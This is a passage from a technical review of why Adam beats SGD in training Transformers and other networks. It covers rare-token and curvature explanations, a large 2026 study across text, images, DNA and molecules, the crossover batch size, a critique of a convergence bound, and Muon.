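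The evidence is weaker for the layers that matter most in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. According to *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), researchers typically don't use Muon for the input and output layers, and they train all non-Muon parameters with another optimizer, usually AdamW. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) lists embeddings, normalization layers and biases among these parameters. A standard Muon run therefore still uses per-coordinate scaling in the layers where tokens of very different frequency have their own weights.

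The SCALE experiments partly fill this gap. One version normalized the singular values of every weight matrix, including the output layer's, and used momentum only in the output layer. It reached perplexities of 22.33 and 16.67 on the two models in the table above, almost the same as Muon's 22.20 and 16.70. So even the output layer doesn't need per-coordinate scaling, as long as something prevents frequent tokens from dominating its steps.

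It is less clear whether per-coordinate scaling would improve Muon. AdaMuon combines the two, and *MuonAll* (2025) cites its gain in training efficiency over Adam as more than 40%. But Muon also beats Adam without the extra scaling, so only a comparison between AdaMuon and Muon could show whether the scaling helps.

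## Testing the explanations against each other

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments designed around a single explanation, each with its own models, data and tuning. This makes it hard to compare the explanations or to tell whether they apply outside language. In June 2026, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues tested them all with the same procedure. They trained more than 3,000 configurations on text, images, human DNA and molecules, using a Transformer and at least one other kind of network for each type of data.

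The researchers clipped gradients to a global norm of at most 1 for both optimizers, so the study compares clipped SGD with clipped Adam. It includes almost no unclipped runs and therefore can't show how much clipping itself contributes. For each batch size, the researchers tuned the learning rate and momentum of both optimizers and compared final training losses. They set Adam's β₁ equal to β₂ so that each optimizer had two hyperparameters to tune.

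Their reference case is a GPT-style model with 50 million parameters, trained on a billion tokens of web text in batches of 1,024 sequences of 256 tokens each. SGD ended at a loss of 3.995 and Adam at 3.683. The difference of 0.312 is 8.5% of Adam's loss and makes SGD's perplexity 37% higher than Adam's.

### Gaps without rare words

If rare words were necessary for the gap, it should disappear when all tokens are about equally common. DNA nearly meets this condition. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues trained a 10-million-parameter GPT on the 2.7 billion letters of a human reference genome. The model's vocabulary had five tokens: the four nucleotides, in similar proportions, and a placeholder for unsequenced positions. With 256 sequences per batch, SGD's loss was 0.127 (about 11%) higher than Adam's.

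That percentage understates the difference. Guessing among four equally likely nucleotides gives a loss of 1.39. According to the reported figures, Adam reached a loss of about 1.15 and SGD about 1.28, so SGD improved on guessing by at most about half as much as Adam did. Percentages of the loss are a poor way to compare tasks, because the starting loss and the lowest achievable loss differ from task to task.

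The gap also persisted when the researchers grouped the nucleotides into fours or sixes. This gave vocabularies of 257 and 4,097 tokens, with token frequencies closer to Zipf's law.

In the molecular task, which has no classes, a small graph Transformer predicted a number related to solubility for each of 250,000 molecules. SGD's average error was still 0.026 (about 20%) higher than Adam's, so rare classes are not necessary for a gap.

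Adam's lead on DNA is compatible with the rare-word explanation, since Kunstner's team never claimed that imbalance was the only cause. The lead on DNA could have a different cause from the main one on English text.

### Imbalanced classes without a clear gap

An experiment by Zhang, Islamov and colleagues bears on whether class imbalance is sufficient to produce the gap between Adam and SGD. They reused the imbalanced ImageNet subset that Kunstner's team had built and reproduced the earlier result with a vision Transformer, finding a gap of 0.183. When they switched to a more modern vision Transformer and added global clipping, the gap fell by about 93%, to 0.012. SGD had the lower loss for most of training and fell behind only near the end.

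This result is striking, but it doesn't isolate the effect of clipping, because the new model also had a different activation function, different normalization and a different first stage for turning images into vectors. Any of these changes could have accounted for most of the result.

A defender could also point out that the models saw each image 300 times. A model that can memorize its data eventually brings the loss close to zero with either optimizer, so a recipe that speeds up both will shrink the final gap. But this doesn't explain why SGD was ahead for so long. The earlier experiments still show that changing only the class frequencies can create a gap in a given model, though the size of that gap evidently depends on the rest of the recipe.

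The full ImageNet-21K dataset is harder to explain this way. It has 19,167 classes with very unequal frequencies, yet an 18-million-parameter vision Transformer reached a lower loss with SGD than with Adam. The difference was 0.851, or about 12%, after one pass through the data with 256 images per batch. So Adam doesn't always beat SGD when a Transformer has thousands of rare classes to learn.

One possible reply is that the small batches allowed about 50,000 steps, and slow learning on rare classes does less harm when there are many steps. The study doesn't split the loss by class frequency, so it doesn't show whether SGD learned the rare classes.

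### Attention and differences between layers

Some researchers had suspected softmax attention. To test this, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues replaced every attention layer in the 50-million-parameter GPT with a gated convolution, which combines each token with a fixed window of earlier ones:

h(X) = (X ∗ W + b) ⊗ σ(X ∗ V + c)

The second factor lies between 0 and 1 and controls how much of the first gets through. The gap grew from 0.312 to 0.454. A model with linear attention also did better with Adam, so softmax attention isn't necessary for the gap.

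They then trained selected layers of the GPT with Adam and the rest with SGD, as Zhao and colleagues had done with Adalayer*. The last column of the table gives the share of the 0.312 that each combination recovers.

| Layers trained with Adam | Training loss | Gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.995 | 0% |
| Normalization | 3.962 | 11% |
| Embedding | 3.891 | 33% |
| Output | 3.780 | 69% |
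| Output and normalization | 3.737 | 83% |
| Output, normalization and embedding | 3.719 | 88% |
| All | 3.683 | 100% |

Using Adam only on the output layer closes more than two thirds of the gap. This is the best evidence in the study for the rare-word explanation, because each token has its own weights in the output layer. Using Adam only on the embedding layer closes a third of the gap, but adding it there closes only 6 more percentage points once the other two parts of the model use Adam.

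The shares may differ in larger models. With a vocabulary of 50,257 and vectors of 384 numbers, the embedding and output layers together hold almost four fifths of this model's parameters, but they usually hold a few percent in models with billions of parameters. The hybrids also had an extra learning rate and momentum to tune, which probably helped them somewhat.

The last architectural test changed ResNet-50 step by step towards ConvNeXt, a later convolutional network that borrows design choices from vision Transformers. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues made three changes to ResNet-50, each on top of the one before:

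- LayerNorm, which normalizes each image separately, replaced batch normalization.
- GeLU, a smooth activation function, replaced ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero.
- Depthwise convolutions, which process each channel separately, replaced ordinary ones, which mix the channels.

They trained every version for one pass over ImageNet-21K with 1,024 images per batch.

| Network | Adam's loss | SGD's loss | Lead, as a share of Adam's loss |
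| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 6.133 | 5.337 | SGD, 13.0% |
| With LayerNorm | 7.725 | 7.162 | SGD, 7.3% |
| With LayerNorm and GeLU | 6.275 | 6.306 | Adam, 0.5% |
| With all three changes | 6.071 | 6.791 | Adam, 11.9% |
| ConvNeXt | 5.955 | 6.880 | Adam, 15.5% |

The reversal comes mostly from SGD getting worse. From ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt, Adam's loss fell by 0.18, while SGD's rose by 1.54. Plain ResNet-50 with SGD has the lowest loss in the table.

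The changes also reinforce each other. Each one alone left SGD ahead by 7% to 11%. Together, the three changes shifted the loss gap by 1.52, while their separate shifts add up to only 0.59. An experiment that tests one component at a time could therefore miss most of its effect.

It's unclear whether these results refute the curvature explanation. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues conclude that differences between a network's components don't always favour Adam, but they didn't compute the Hessian of any of these networks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had measured very unequal curvature in a standard vision Transformer, and curvature in the modern version may be more even. Nobody has checked whether curvature becomes more unequal on the way from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt, which would be a good test of the explanation.

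*On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers*, from August 2026, is the main published restatement of the curvature explanation since then. According to the paper, Adam's advantage requires a nearly block-diagonal Hessian whose blocks differ from one another. It traces these differences partly to the softmax in attention and partly to imbalanced data, so the curvature explanation conflicts less with the rare-word explanation. In a small Transformer with Zipf-distributed tokens, the embedding layer's blocks differed from the start, while the output layer's blocks began to differ only during training.

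This version is compatible with SGD working better than Adam on ResNet-50, but doesn't explain why it does. According to the thesis, why Adam lacks an advantage on convolutional networks is largely an open question, because its author hasn't verified that these networks have nearly block-diagonal Hessians.

### The crossover batch size

Batch size had the most consistent effect in the study. For a fixed number of training samples, larger batches shifted the advantage towards Adam on all four kinds of data and with both kinds of network. Adam reaches a lower loss than SGD above a certain batch size, which Zhang, Islamov and colleagues call the crossover batch size.

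Most combinations of data and network had a crossover within the tested range. A GPT with 250 million parameters and a vision Transformer with 128 million also had one. The trend was the same with weight decay and on held-out data.

For two combinations of model and dataset, the same optimizer led at every batch size tested. On DNA, Adam was ahead even with a single sequence per batch. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K, SGD was still ahead at 65,536 images per batch after four passes over the data.

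Xie and colleagues had found a different ranking of the two optimizers for a smaller network of the same family. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 reached a lower training loss with Adam at every batch size from 16 to 1,024. Adam's lead grew from 0.014 to 0.038 over that range, so the trend with batch size was the same. Xie and colleagues had fixed SGD's momentum at 0.9, which may have worsened its results.

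The crossover came at much larger batch sizes for images than for text, but part of this difference may arise because batch size counts images or sequences rather than predictions. Each image requires one prediction, while each text sequence in this study requires 256. A batch of 4,096 images therefore has as many predictions as a batch of 16 text sequences, and SGD was ahead at both sizes. This conversion is rough because predictions within a text aren't independent. It also fails for DNA, where each sequence has 1,024 predictions and Adam still outperformed SGD.

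Like the earlier batch-size experiments, this trend is some evidence against the heavy-tailed noise explanation. However, clipping could have already removed the harm from extreme gradients, in which case the remaining gap has other causes. The study can't rule this out because it didn't measure the noise or repeat the batch-size comparison without clipping.

The crossover also depends on how long training lasts. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues trained the vision Transformer for 4 and 16 passes at fixed batch sizes, and the gap between the optimizers shrank towards zero with longer training, whichever had been ahead.

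On web text, SGD was at a disadvantage later in training as well as at the start. Copies of the GPT that switched from Adam to SGD after 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the run all fell behind. At best, they roughly matched an Adam run with a constant learning rate.

### Tied momentum and small batches

At small batch sizes, Adam needs to average squared gradients over many steps to compute v. Setting β₁ equal to β₂ averages the momentum over just as many steps, so it responds slowly to new gradients. When Zhang, Islamov and colleagues tuned the two separately on the 50-million-parameter GPT, Adam came close to SGD at β₂ = 0.999 with 16 sequences per batch, but needed β₂ = 0.9999 to do so with one.

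These values roughly fit the half-life rule of Marek and colleagues, with half-lives of about 2.8 million tokens at the first setting and 1.8 million at the second. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* proves that Adam converges to the neighbourhood of a stationary point if β₂ exceeds a threshold, and the threshold in the proof rises as batches get smaller.

Zhang, Islamov and colleagues instead explain their result by arguing that Adam with β₂ close to 1 is essentially SGD, so it does well where SGD does. But a slowly changing v still gives every parameter its own step size. With one sequence per batch, the run had about 3.9 million steps, more than 500 half-lives of v, so Adam had ample time to adapt them.

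The researchers didn't repeat the check on ImageNet-21K, where SGD's lead was largest, so tied momentum may account for part of that lead too. The learning rates tested there were also a factor of ten apart, so Adam's best learning rate may have fallen between two of them.

### A model with two kinds of smoothness

Zhang, Islamov and colleagues also offer a mathematical model of the crossover. It uses normalized SGD with momentum in place of clipped SGD, and Signum in place of Adam. For normalized SGD, it uses the ordinary smoothness constant L₂, which limits how far the gradient can change per unit of distance. For Signum, it uses the maximum-norm constant L∞, which Xie and colleagues call H. The model depends on their ratio,

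r = L∞ / L₂

which lies between 1 and the number of parameters d.

For a quadratic loss whose steep and flat directions line up with the parameters, L₂ is the largest curvature and L∞ is the sum of all curvatures. With 1,000 equal curvatures, r is 1,000. If the kth largest of these 1,000 curvatures is instead 1/k of the largest, r is 7.5, and if it is 1/√k, r is about 62. A small r means a few parameters have most of the curvature.

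The next step is a convergence bound that Dmitry Kovalev proved in 2025. Let B be the batch size, T the number of training samples, δ the height of the initial loss above the minimum, and σ²/B the variance of the gradient noise. With the best learning rate and momentum, the bound on the gradient is proportional to

(Lδ)^(1/4) (ρσ)^(1/2) / T^(1/4) + (ρσ)² / (LδTB)^(1/2) + (Lδ)^(3/4) B / ((ρσ)^(1/2) T^(3/4))

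where normalized SGD has L = L₂ and ρ = 1, and Signum has L = L∞ and ρ = √d. Only the last term grows with B, so it decides the comparison for large batches. It is smaller for Signum if L∞^(3/4)/d^(1/4) is below L₂^(3/4), which is the same as

r < d^(1/3)

For d = 1,000, the threshold for r is 10. If r is 5, Signum's last term is 0.59 times that of normalized SGD, but its first term is 8.4 times as large. Normalized SGD therefore has the smaller bound at small batch sizes, and Signum has the smaller bound at large ones. With the constants from one of the paper's illustrations, the bounds cross at a batch size of about 580. If r is 62, Signum's last term is 3.9 times that of normalized SGD, so normalized SGD has the smaller bound at every batch size.

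Zhang, Islamov and colleagues place most of their experiments below the threshold, where a crossover is possible. Signum can also be ahead from a batch size of 1 in this regime, and they assign the DNA model to that case. They place ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21K above the threshold. But they sorted the experiments by outcome and didn't measure r for any network, so the fit isn't a test of the model.

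The Hessian sums of Xie and colleagues are the closest thing to a measurement, and they give an upper limit on L∞ at the end of training. They imply that r is at most about 69 million for GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, where the threshold is about 500, and at most about 26,000 for ResNet-18, where the threshold is about 220. If r were near these limits, SGD should win on both networks at every batch size, but Adam won on both. The true ratios may be far lower, but for r to fall below the threshold on GPT-2, the limit would have to be too high by a factor of more than 100,000. Maes and colleagues had already warned that most theoretical assumptions poorly describe how Adam depends on the choice of coordinates.

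There is also a problem in the derivation. Before anyone chooses the best settings, the bound is

δB/(ηT) + ρσ√B/(αT) + √α ρσ/√B + Lη + Lη/α

where η is the learning rate and α is 1 − β. L and ρ appear only in the numerators, and neither is ever smaller for Signum. So for any η, α and B, Signum's bound is at least as high as that of normalized SGD, and there can be no crossover.

The simplified formula gives a crossover because it assumes a small α, and the crossover falls outside the range where that assumption holds. In the example with r = 5, normalized SGD would need an α of about 18 at the crossover, but α equals 1 − β and can't exceed 1.

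The full bound always favours normalized SGD because Signum's bound limits the sum of the absolute gradient entries rather than the gradient's length. For a gradient spread evenly over all d parameters, that sum is √d times the length, and dividing Signum's bound by √d to compensate would put Signum ahead at every batch size. For less even gradients, the result depends on how uneven they are, which the model does not include.

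The crossover is thus an experimental finding that no satisfactory bound explains. The stochastic differential equations of Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues are a better guide to its direction. Orvieto, the June study's senior author, relies on them for intuition in the lecture *Training LLMs* (2026). The lecture also concludes that a batch size of 1 is optimal for SGD, whereas sign-like methods have their own optimal batch size.

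### Muon and larger models

The largest language model that Zhang, Islamov and colleagues tested had 250 million parameters and was trained on 5 billion tokens, and they didn't test Muon. Both limits matter because laboratories now use variants of Muon to train much larger models. Orvieto argues that understanding the gap between Adam and SGD is fundamental to understanding the gap between Muon and Adam, because both depend on the norm used to measure an optimizer's steps.

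The evidence doesn't yet show whether Muon's lead over Adam also grows with batch size. In the 30-million-parameter search by Marek and colleagues, the differences between optimizers widened with larger batches. But *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) found that, on a 320-million-parameter Llama model, Muon needed fewer samples than AdamW to reach a target loss, and that this lead narrowed at the largest batch sizes.

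The curvature explanation has influenced how engineers apply Muon. Because each attention head forms its own block in the Hessian, *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* recommends applying Muon to each head's query and key weights separately. According to the thesis, DeepSeek adopted this design for V4.1 Flash and cited the work on block heterogeneity, while the developers of Kimi K3 arrived at it independently.
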